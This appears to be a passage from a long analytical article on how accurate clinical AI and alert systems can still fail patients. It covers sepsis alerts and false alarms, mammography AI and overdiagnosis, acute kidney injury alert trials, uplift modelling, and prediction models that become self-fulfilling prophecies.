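| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

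Version 2 did better at every site, and about as well as in Epic's own tests. By contrast, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's tools generally did worse in outside tests than the company had reported. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that most of those tests were of first-generation models. But in August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old sepsis model, compared with 95 using the new one.

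Most of the new model's alerts are still false. At MetroHealth, in Cleveland, sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the visits analysed and the model's sensitivity was 60%, both close to the figures for the hypothetical stricter alert. But its specificity was 96% instead of 98%, which is largely why its positive predictive value was 20% instead of 38%.

These figures count each visit once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues also checked how often sepsis followed within four hours of a score above the threshold. By that measure, the positive predictive value was 2% to 4%, and staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one true case. The researchers recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first one.

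The study may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and the alerts may have prompted some of those orders. The analysis also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available. The accuracy figures don't measure whether staff acted on the alerts or whether patients did better.

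### An accurate tool that doctors stopped opening

People can also stop using an adviser that is nearly always right. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, covering 1,138 patients in an Israeli emergency department. Doctors in one unit could use the system, while those in a parallel unit could not. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% during the trial.

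The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED also fell by 28% with each hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance four hours later. Yesil blames tiredness for the decline over the whole study. But doctors begin each shift afresh, so a decline within shifts doesn't explain a decline over four weeks unless their hours changed. Over those weeks, the novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned when the system was worth opening. The odds of using it were three times as high for radiology consultations. The later hours of a shift may also have been busier, so tiredness might not explain even the decline within shifts.

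Doctors chose when to open SHAKED rather than responding to a stream of false alarms, so this isn't strictly alert fatigue. But it does suggest that accuracy isn't enough to keep busy people consulting an adviser. Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload, but they measured it in patients and visits per year, which is a poor measure of how rushed a doctor is at a particular hour.

Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. A registry entry that appears to be for this trial, republished by Syfrah (2025), describes an observational comparison between two wings of the department. Without random assignment, differences between the wings could have hidden a benefit or a harm.

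### When useful alerts compete for attention

Hospitals tend to judge alerts one at a time, but the same person has to respond to all of them. Ancker and colleagues' estimate gives a rough idea of the consequences. Suppose a doctor acts on half of reminders when there is one per visit, and that each additional reminder lowers the chance of acting on any of them by 30%:

| Reminders per visit | Chance of acting on each | Reminders acted on per 100 visits |
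|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 35% | 70 |
| 3 | 25% | 74 |
| 4 | 17% | 69 |
| 5 | 12% | 60 |
| 6 | 8% | 50 |

In 100 visits, the doctor acts on the fourth reminder 17 times but acts on 22 fewer of the other reminders. If all the reminders are equally valuable, patients would be better off without the fourth. A study that counted only responses to the new reminder would still report a success. The calculation treats an observed association as cause and effect, so it can't establish how many reminders are too many. The median in Ancker and colleagues' data was 3.2 reminders per visit.

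Alerts that people do act on also take time. Suppose each check in the earlier example takes ten minutes. Checking every patient flagged by the looser alert instead of the stricter one would find four more cases but require about 82 more checks, which works out to nearly three and a half hours per additional case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the nurses would otherwise have done with the time. An alert that blocks an order until the doctor responds is harder to ignore, but it takes even more time away from other work.

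One response is to limit how many cases reach each person. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes a system that accounts for how a person's accuracy changes with the number of cases. The estimate of this effect comes from an experiment where participants classified 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects as hostile or not.

### Fewer alerts and better outcomes

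A South Korean hospital may be an example of fewer alerts accompanying better outcomes. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, studied DeepCARS, which predicts cardiac arrest from four routine vital signs. In earlier studies, it had produced fewer alerts than a conventional warning score with the same sensitivity. During 2023, it raised alerts for 2,906 of 35,627 admissions. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours, and 1.06% of them had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the remaining patients with alerts. The first group also had fewer deaths in hospital, at 1.70% compared with 2.74%.

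The trial wasn't randomised, and it compared alerts staff acted on with alerts they didn't, so it can't show that fewer alerts caused the improvement. The percentages amount to about 15 cardiac arrests in one group and 31 in the other. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone responded would apparently have counted in the group without action, which would make acting on alerts look more effective than it was. Several of the researchers worked for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS.

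Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a system that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team, the specialists who attend deteriorating patients. After its introduction, the team received more calls and fewer patients died. This is also only an association, but a dedicated team may be able to handle alerts that would overload a ward nurse with other work.

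## Finding more disease without improving health

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that a woman who never had a mammogram would die of something else without knowing she had cancer. A radiologist who finds such a cancer has made a correct diagnosis, but the woman may have surgery that can't help her. *Overdiagnosis* is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person. *Overtreatment* is treatment the person didn't need, and it causes most of the harm from overdiagnosis.

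Overdiagnosis differs from a false positive, in which a woman has no cancer and further tests usually show this within weeks. An overdiagnosed woman has a real cancer, which a biopsy confirms, and neither she nor her doctor can find out that it was harmless. Researchers can detect overdiagnosis only by comparing large groups of people.

Measures of accuracy don't reveal overdiagnosis, because they count each overdiagnosed cancer as a correct detection. An adviser that finds more harmless cancers will have a higher sensitivity and a higher positive predictive value.

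Estimates of overdiagnosis rates vary widely. Allegretto, in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, reports a British estimate that 3.7% of screen-detected cancers are overdiagnosed. *Risk stratification by ultrasound and mammography for screen-detected non-palpable breast cancer* cites a much more pessimistic American analysis. Diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, rose from 10 to about 90 per 100,000 women over 50 between the 1980s and the early 2000s. According to the analysis, only 8 of every 122 additional early-stage cancers would have become advanced.

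### The first mammography software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, after promising tests on selected images, and the public insurer Medicare raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

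By then there was already evidence against it. In 2007, researchers published an analysis of 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted CAD during the study. At those seven, the results changed as follows:

| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
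| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

The fall in specificity and the 19.7% rise in biopsies were statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was not. About 5.5 in every 1,000 mammograms in the study came from women with cancer, so if the 3.6-point rise in sensitivity was real, radiologists would have found 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 mammograms. The 3-point fall in specificity added about 30 false positives per 1,000. For each additional cancer found, radiologists would have recalled about 150 extra women, and about 15 extra women would have had biopsies.

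The additional cancers were also the kind most likely to be harmless, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which rose from 28% to 37% of all cancers found. This may be because CAD tended to mark calcifications, the tiny calcium deposits that often accompany DCIS. These figures are uncertain, since only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD, and the facilities chose whether to adopt it.

Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer digital mammograms, 495,818 read with CAD and 129,807 without. Specificity was about the same this time, at 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without, but CAD still brought no benefit. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both cases. They again found more DCIS with CAD (1.2 per 1,000, compared with 0.9 without).

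Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. CAD may have impaired their performance, which is plausible because earlier research had found that radiologists were more likely to dismiss a visible cancer if CAD hadn't marked it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result. These radiologists typically used CAD for 93% of their mammograms, and the facilities where they worked without it may have differed in other ways.

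A randomised trial in England was more favourable to CAD. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with the two readers that are standard in Europe. Most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read both ways. Of the 227 cancers, one reader with CAD found 198 and two readers found 199, but one reader with CAD recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for two readers. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably accept the extra recalls. But the trial did not report how one reader would have done without CAD, which is what the American studies measured. If CAD made no difference in the English trial, one reader alone would have found about as many cancers as two.

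### Modern AI in breast screening

The evidence for today's AI is much better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher, but radiologists were told to read the image themselves before displaying the marks.

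*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the group without it. They recalled 83 more women, of whom 76 had cancer and only seven did not. They also did 44% fewer readings.

Other studies suggest the same. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in PRAIM, a German project in which radiologists chose whether to use AI for each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each image. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports results from Denmark before and after its screening programme introduced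 AI.

| Study | Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | With AI | Unnecessary recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, randomised | 5.0 | 6.4 | False positives 1.4% without AI, 1.5% with it |
| PRAIM, radiologists' choice | 5.7 | 6.7 | All recalls 3.8% without AI, 3.7% with it |
| AI-STREAM, not randomised | 5.0 | 5.7 | No significant change in recalls |
| Denmark, before and after | 7.0 | 8.2 | False positives 2.4% before, 1.6% after |

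Better software is probably the main reason for the improvement over CAD, but the way radiologists use it matters too. CAD put up to four marks on the average mammogram, and nearly all were false. In MASAI, radiologists saw no marks on most images and often overruled the AI, recalling only 39% of the women it rated as extra-high risk. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that recalls fell by 11% when programmes used AI to sort mammograms by risk. When AI replaced one of the two readers, the change in recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. Recalls rose most where a flag from either the AI or the radiologist was enough for a recall.

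Overdiagnosis is still possible. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive and 23 were in situ. Hernström and colleagues stress that the AI group had no more low-grade DCIS, the type most likely to be harmless, than the control group. They also stress that radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with AI and 6 without it. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grow slowly.

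The German results are more worrying. Detections of DCIS rose by 68%, accounting for 0.6 of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women. Detections of invasive cancer rose by only 8%, which could be chance, and radiologists using AI found fewer invasive cancers of the most aggressive grade. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for radiologists' tendency to use AI on more normal-looking mammograms, but the adjustment may be incomplete.

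### Outcomes that overdiagnosis can't improve

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening, usually because it has caused symptoms. A harmless cancer causes no symptoms, so finding more harmless cancers can't reduce the number of interval cancers. If an AI reduces that number, some of the extra cancers it found must have been worth finding early.

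Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published MASAI's figures in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI was not more than 20% worse. Chance could easily explain the difference of 11 women, although Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reported that AI had reduced interval cancers.

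The trial's significant rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is weaker evidence of a health benefit than it seems, because finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and about 11 fewer interval cancers, so about 65 more women were diagnosed overall. If those 65 cancers had all been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

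The 65 additional diagnoses aren't proof of overdiagnosis either. The women were randomly assigned, so the two groups should have begun with about the same number of cancers. Many of the 65 cancers not found in the group without AI may appear at the next screening or cause symptoms later, which would mean that screening with AI led to earlier diagnoses. If they never appear, the additional diagnoses were unnecessary. Two years is too short to tell, and if the group without AI switches to AI in the meantime, researchers lose the comparison. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the small, invasive tumours in MASAI suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That inference is reasonable, but it is based on the type of cancer, not on what happened to the women.

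The number of advanced cancers per 1,000 women screened is a more direct measure. The share of cancers that are advanced can mislead, because it falls whenever screening finds more harmless ones. In MASAI, the screening and interval results together include 82 women with tumours over 2 cm in the AI group and 96 in the other group. The difference is encouraging, but again too small to rule out chance.

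Deaths are the most important outcome and the slowest to measure. Survival rates are a poor substitute. If 20 of 100 women with breast cancer die of it, 80% survive. If screening then finds 25 more women with harmless cancers, 84% survive, although the same 20 women die.

Even the effect on interval cancers is hard to establish. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction as large as the one in MASAI. England's EDITH trial, which began recruiting in late 2026, is the closest to that size so far. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Interval cancers have longer to appear in England, where women are screened every three years, than in Sweden, where they are screened every 18 months to two years, so a smaller trial might be enough.

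Another approach is to use AI to choose who needs a better test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women whose mammograms were clear but whom an AI rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among women who had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This is a better measure than the number of cancers found. But the AI had selected both groups, so the result shows the value of MRI for these women. It doesn't show whether the AI chose them better than another method would have.

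### More polyps and more colonoscopies

Sánchez names colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps. AI helps doctors find more adenomas, most of which would never become cancer. Doctors remove the adenomas they find and use their number and size to decide how soon the patient must come back. Yuichi Mori and colleagues pooled nine randomised trials in 2023 and found that AI raised the share of patients who qualified for intensive surveillance, which means frequent colonoscopies, from 8.4% to 11.3% under American guidelines and from 6.1% to 7.4% under European ones. The extra appointments may delay those of patients with symptoms.

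The case for AI rests largely on the link between doctors' detection rates and their patients' risk of bowel cancer, but that link was found among doctors working without AI. A doctor who finds many adenomas unaided probably inspects the bowel thoroughly, and so also finds more dangerous growths. If the extra adenomas found with AI are mostly tiny, AI could raise a doctor's detection rate without giving patients the same protection.

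In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against using AI to detect polyps. The same year, an international panel writing in the *BMJ* weakly recommended against routine use because it expected AI to have little effect on cancer and deaths while increasing the burden of surveillance.

### A correct alert and another scan

Correct AI findings can also lead to more tests in emergency care. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) asked 231 doctors in Türkiye to read 20 chest X-rays in an online survey. Half the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Doctors gave their opinion, saw the AI's result, and then said whether they would order a CT scan, which is more accurate but costs more and exposes the patient to more radiation.

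After doctors saw the AI's result, the share of responses in favour of a CT scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. It rose by 31.6 percentage points for patients with a pneumothorax and by 5.7 for those without. Cırıl and colleagues conclude that AI redirects CT use instead of reducing it. In subtle cases, doctors initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times, and they ordered a scan in 211 of those responses after seeing the AI's result.

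The size of the increase is doubtful because doctors answered different questions before and after seeing the AI's result. Those who were certain at first that they saw a pneumothorax were counted as not wanting a scan, although some would surely have ordered one. The change of question may also explain much of the 5.7-point rise among patients without a pneumothorax, since the AI had correctly marked nothing on their X-rays.

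If that rise is real, it matters more when few patients have a pneumothorax. Suppose 1% of patients who have a chest X-ray in an emergency department have one, rather than half, as in the survey. Among 1,000 patients, AI would lead to about 3 additional scans of people with the condition and 56 of people without it. The AI made no mistakes in the survey, so in practice false alarms would add to the 56. Some of the 3 patients might not benefit either, because a small pneumothorax can heal without treatment.

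## Accurate risk predictions that do not say what will help

Identifying a patient in serious danger does not help if doctors cannot change the outcome. A person's *risk* is the chance that something bad will happen to them, while a *treatment effect* is the difference an action makes to their outcome. Hospitals often use predicted risk to decide whom to help, which works only if the people at most risk also gain the most from help.

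### The riskiest patients may not be the ones to help

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients at risk of kidney failure and a specialist team with time to visit 1,000 of them. The 1,000 patients in Group A each have a 30% risk, which a visit doesn't change. The 1,000 patients in Group B each have a 10% risk, which a visit halves. The hospital's risk score gives every patient's true risk, and the team visits the patients with the highest scores.

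| Patients the team visits | Kidney failures in group A | Kidney failures in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Group A (highest risk) | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Group B (most benefit) | 300 | 50 | 350 |

With the risk score, all the visits go to group A and prevent nothing. If visits sometimes caused harm, for example by leading to unnecessary drugs, patients would be worse off than without the score.

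The wrong score does better on measures of accuracy here. The risk score is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.66. A score that ranked group B first would save 50 patients from kidney failure, but its AUC for predicting kidney failure would be 0.34, which is worse than guessing.

Visiting the riskiest patients first would prevent the most kidney failures if visits lowered everyone's risk by the same proportion. For example, halving every patient's risk would prevent 150 kidney failures in group A but only 50 in group B. So risk is often a reasonable guide to benefit, but someone has to check whether it is.

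That check is difficult because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Past treatment also distorts the records. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) warns that most prediction models come from data in which some patients had already received the treatment the model is meant to guide. Suppose patients with a certain warning sign have a 30% risk of death without antibiotics and a 5% risk with them, and 90% of those in the records received antibiotics. Their recorded death rate is 7.5%. If 10% of patients without the sign die, an accurate model will give patients with the sign a lower risk score. A doctor who withholds antibiotics because of that low score raises the patient's risk from 5% to 30%.

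### A trial of alerts that were nearly always right

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether correct alerts help patients. Acute kidney injury, a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood, occurs in about 15% of hospital patients, and doctors record fewer than half of these cases.

The alerts came from a simple rule that applied the diagnostic criteria directly. A patient qualified if creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys are working badly, had risen by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the previous week. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have the condition, because of laboratory errors, so false alarms can't be the reason if the alerts didn't help.

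The trial ran in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island from March 2018 to December 2019. Software randomly assigned each patient to alerts or usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever a doctor or anyone else who could order treatment opened the patient's record. It included a link to suggested tests but no advice specific to the patient. In the usual care group, the software logged the alert without showing it.

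The alerts changed care slightly. Staff ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts versus 34.8% of those without, ordered urine tests for 17.0% versus 14.9%, and recorded the kidney injury for 70.0% versus 63.0%. But the main outcome (worsening injury, dialysis or death within 14 days) occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so the alerts are unlikely to have reduced these outcomes by more than about 7%.

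Wilson and colleagues point out that acute kidney injury has varied causes and no proven strategy for limiting it. The alert correctly identified patients in danger, but it gave doctors little idea of what would help a particular patient.

### More deaths in two of the hospitals

The average concealed a large difference between hospitals. The counts of deaths within 14 days were:

| Hospitals | With alerts | Without alerts |
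|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

In the non-teaching hospitals, patients in the alert group were 1.82 times as likely to die as those in the group without alerts (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72), or 1.58 times as likely (1.08 to 2.31) after adjustment for differences between patients. The death rate in the group without alerts wasn't unusually low, since 8.6% of similar patients in those hospitals had also died in the two years before the trial.

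There are good reasons to doubt that the alerts killed anyone. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they chose to split them into teaching and non-teaching hospitals after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, so one of those splits could easily show a large difference by chance. The planned comparison across all six gave only borderline evidence that the alerts' effect on deaths varied between hospitals (p = 0.05). The two non-teaching hospitals also had only 765 of the 6,030 patients.

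The changes in care were also too small to explain the deaths easily. Deaths rose by 7 percentage points in the two hospitals, while orders for intravenous fluids rose by about 4 points across the whole trial. If fluid orders rose by a similar amount in those two hospitals, the extra deaths outnumbered the extra patients given fluids. Wilson and colleagues tested whether fluids, drugs, specialist consultations or the number of other alerts accounted for the deaths, and none did. They suggest the alerts may have distracted doctors from more important work or pushed them to act unnecessarily, but they had no direct evidence of either.

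They call the finding "hypothesis generating", but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed them to enrol patients without consent, "proved incorrect". The evidence better supports the first, more cautious statement. The lack of an overall benefit is well established, but the harm in some hospitals is a possibility that other researchers would need to confirm.

### Telling doctors what to do

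Wilson (2025), in lecture slides titled *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients*, lists four reasons an alert may fail. Doctors may already know about the problem, they may not care about it, they may have no specific action to take, or the action may make no difference. Wilson thinks the last two are the main obstacles for kidney injury.

Three later trials gave doctors more specific advice. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), alerts prompted doctors to stop drugs that might damage the kidneys. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), doctors at a hospital in Nanjing received text messages with general treatment advice. In the trial that Wilson's slides describe, a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed each patient's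 record and sent individual recommendations, typically within an hour of the injury.

| Advice | Patients | Example of changed care | Deaths with advice | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert naming the condition (2021) | 6,030 | Injury recorded for 70% of patients, up from 63% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Alert about specific drugs | 5,060 | A drug stopped for 61%, up from 56% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| Text message with general advice | 2,208 | Urine tested for 36%, up from 13% | 35.6% | 34.0% |
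| Individual recommendations | 4,003 | 34% of recommendations carried out, up from 24% | 9.6% | 9.2% |

The figures are for deaths within 14 days, or 28 days in Nanjing. None of the differences in deaths is statistically significant.

In the trial of individual recommendations, the advice may have changed too little of what doctors did. The doctor and pharmacist wrote recommendations for all the patients but sent only half of them, and doctors who never saw the advice still carried out 24% of its recommendations. Sending the advice led doctors to carry out about one extra recommendation for every three patients.

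In Nanjing, by contrast, care changed a great deal. Doctors gave new intravenous fluids to 83% of patients with alerts and 62% of those without, and more than halved the use of anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. Patients with alerts did no better. Slightly more of them died or needed dialysis, but chance could explain both differences. This is the clearest sign that much of the recommended care has little effect on these patients' outcomes.

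The trial of alerts about drugs had the most encouraging results. The combined outcome of worsening injury, dialysis or death occurred in 23.1% of patients with alerts and 25.3% of those without (p = 0.09). Among patients taking proton pump inhibitors, a common type of stomach medicine, the figures were 27% and 31%. This difference was statistically significant, and the researchers had specified the subgroup in advance.

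Stopping the stomach medicine can't explain most of that difference. Doctors stopped it for 22% of patients with alerts and 17% of those without. If the extra 5% of patients had average risk and stopping the drug had eliminated that risk, the outcome rate would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, not 4. Wilson and colleagues estimate that stopping the drug accounted for only about 11% of the effect. The rest would have to come from other changes in care or from chance.

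### Pooled results and a natural experiment in Wales

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients, including the trials from 2021, 2023 and Nanjing:

| Outcome | Relative risk with alerts | 95% confidence interval | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.96 | 0.89 to 1.03 | Low |
| Worsening kidney injury | 0.91 | 0.84 to 0.99 | Moderate |
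| Dialysis | 1.16 | 1.05 to 1.28 | Very low |

The result for worsening injury comes from five studies, three of them randomised trials. The randomised and non-randomised studies had significantly different results, and none of the randomised trials found a significant reduction by itself. The increase in dialysis is ambiguous, because alerts could lead doctors to start dialysis in patients who would have recovered without it, or to start it sooner in patients who needed it.

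Trials might miss a benefit of alerts because doctors who receive them for some patients learn to treat the others better too. Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues avoided this problem in *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury* by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold in Wales, where the whole health service had adopted the alerts. A patient whose creatinine has risen by 51% sets off an alert, and one whose creatinine has risen by 49% usually doesn't. Because the two are otherwise much alike, the researchers could estimate the alerts' effect without a trial.

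The estimated effect of alerts in hospital was 1.3 percentage points more deaths within a year, but the interval ran from 3.1 points fewer to 4.7 points more. About 30% of patients just below the threshold died within a year, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The method measures the effect only near the threshold, so it can't show whether alerts help patients whose creatinine has doubled or tripled.

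### Predicting kidney injury with machine learning

Warning doctors before damage occurs gives them time to act, but it may not improve outcomes. ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* describes a University of Chicago experiment with 180 patients whom a machine-learning score had identified as being at risk. Half of them saw a kidney specialist early. Within a week, 38.9% of the 180 had developed kidney injury and 16.1% (29 patients) had developed a more severe form, according to ReachMD's *Early Nephrology Consultation Didn’t Improve AKI Outcomes* (2026). Early consultation made no significant difference to kidney outcomes, but 29 severe cases are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

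*AI Alerts Did Not Reduce Kidney Events* (Kane-Gill, 2026) describes a much larger trial of 5,939 patients in eight hospitals. A deep-learning model continuously predicted each patient's risk of moderate or severe kidney injury in the next 48 hours. Pharmacists reviewed the alerts and sent recommendations to doctors. The comparison group had ordinary alerts in the patient's record.

In the AI group, 50.8% of patients died, started dialysis or had a lasting rise in creatinine, compared with 42.9% in the comparison group. This difference is weak evidence of harm because the researchers had randomised hospital services instead of individual patients, and the AI group was older and had more heart failure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.05 (interval 0.82 to 1.35). The researchers attribute the lack of a clear benefit partly to their use of email instead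 of phone calls, and to the many alerts that gave the pharmacists nothing to act on. More accurate predictions wouldn't solve the second problem, because a patient can be at high risk even if their doctors are already doing everything useful.

### Sending alerts to the patients they help

Another approach is to predict the benefit of an alert directly. *Uplift modelling* estimates how much an action will change a particular person's outcome. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Learning Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury* says the method is common in marketing. With data from a past trial of alerts, researchers can predict each patient's outcome with and without an alert, then take the difference. In the example of groups A and B, the estimated benefit would be zero for everyone in A and 5 percentage points for everyone in B.

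Wilson's group at Yale tested this in 2,046 patients with acute kidney injury. The model estimated each patient's probability of benefiting from an alert. Alerts appeared only for patients with a probability above 50% in the "recommended" group, and only for those below 50% in the "anti-recommended" group. If the model correctly predicts who benefits, the recommended group should have better outcomes.

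This design makes a real difference easier to detect, but it doesn't show whether any alerts are worthwhile. Suppose half the patients have high scores, and 20% of patients have a bad outcome without alerts:

| True effect of an alert | No alerts | Recommended | Anti-recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points fewer bad outcomes for high scorers, 4 more for low scorers | 20% | 18% | 22% |
| 1 point more for high scorers, 5 more for low scorers | 20% | 20.5% | 22.5% |

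In the second row, the recommended group does better than the anti-recommended group, but the hospital would do best to switch the alerts off. The trial had no group without alerts, so it can't distinguish the two cases. It was also fairly small. If about a fifth of patients had a bad outcome, it would reliably detect only a difference of about five percentage points or more between the groups.

The trial enrolled patients between February and August 2024, and its results appeared in a public registry in October 2025. No journal article seems to have followed, so for now the trial is useful mainly for its design. According to the registry entry republished by Syfrah, the alert was again largely informational and gave no recommendations for the individual patient. Even a perfectly targeted alert can't help much if it doesn't lead doctors to do something useful.

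### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

In the kidney trials, a high predicted risk led to more care. In other settings it can lead to less, because doctors may decide that a demanding treatment isn't worth giving to someone who will probably die anyway. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that helps make itself true. If a model predicts that a patient will die, and doctors therefore withhold treatment that would have saved the patient, the prediction will be recorded as correct.

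*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a model can make patients worse off even if it still ranks them well by risk after a hospital starts using it.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cancer patients and has always given all of them the same treatment. Half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive for a year. The other half have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive for a year. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts these survival rates exactly. The hospital then withholds the treatment from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%, which means everyone with a fast-growing tumour. Without treatment, only 20% of them survive for a year.

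The table compares this with a hospital that uses the same predictions to give those patients an extra treatment, which raises their survival to 70%:

| | Before the model | Treatment withheld | Extra treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Deaths within a year | 450 | 550 | 300 |
| The model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

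According to pharmaphorum's *Why relying on AI outcome models may not be a good idea*, hospitals usually monitor a model by how well it separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. Here, that check would lead a hospital to keep using the model to withhold treatment, even though this causes 100 more deaths, because the model looks better when the difference in survival between the two groups grows. The hospital would stop using the model to give extra treatment, which saves 150 lives, because the two groups then survive equally often and the model looks useless.

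Checking calibration would show that something had changed, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. But the model would also look miscalibrated in the hospital that gave extra treatment, where 70% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes, and they call such a model useless for decisions. That conclusion is slightly too strong if survival is the only outcome counted, because a model that led doctors to skip a gruelling treatment with no effect on survival would stay well calibrated and be very useful.

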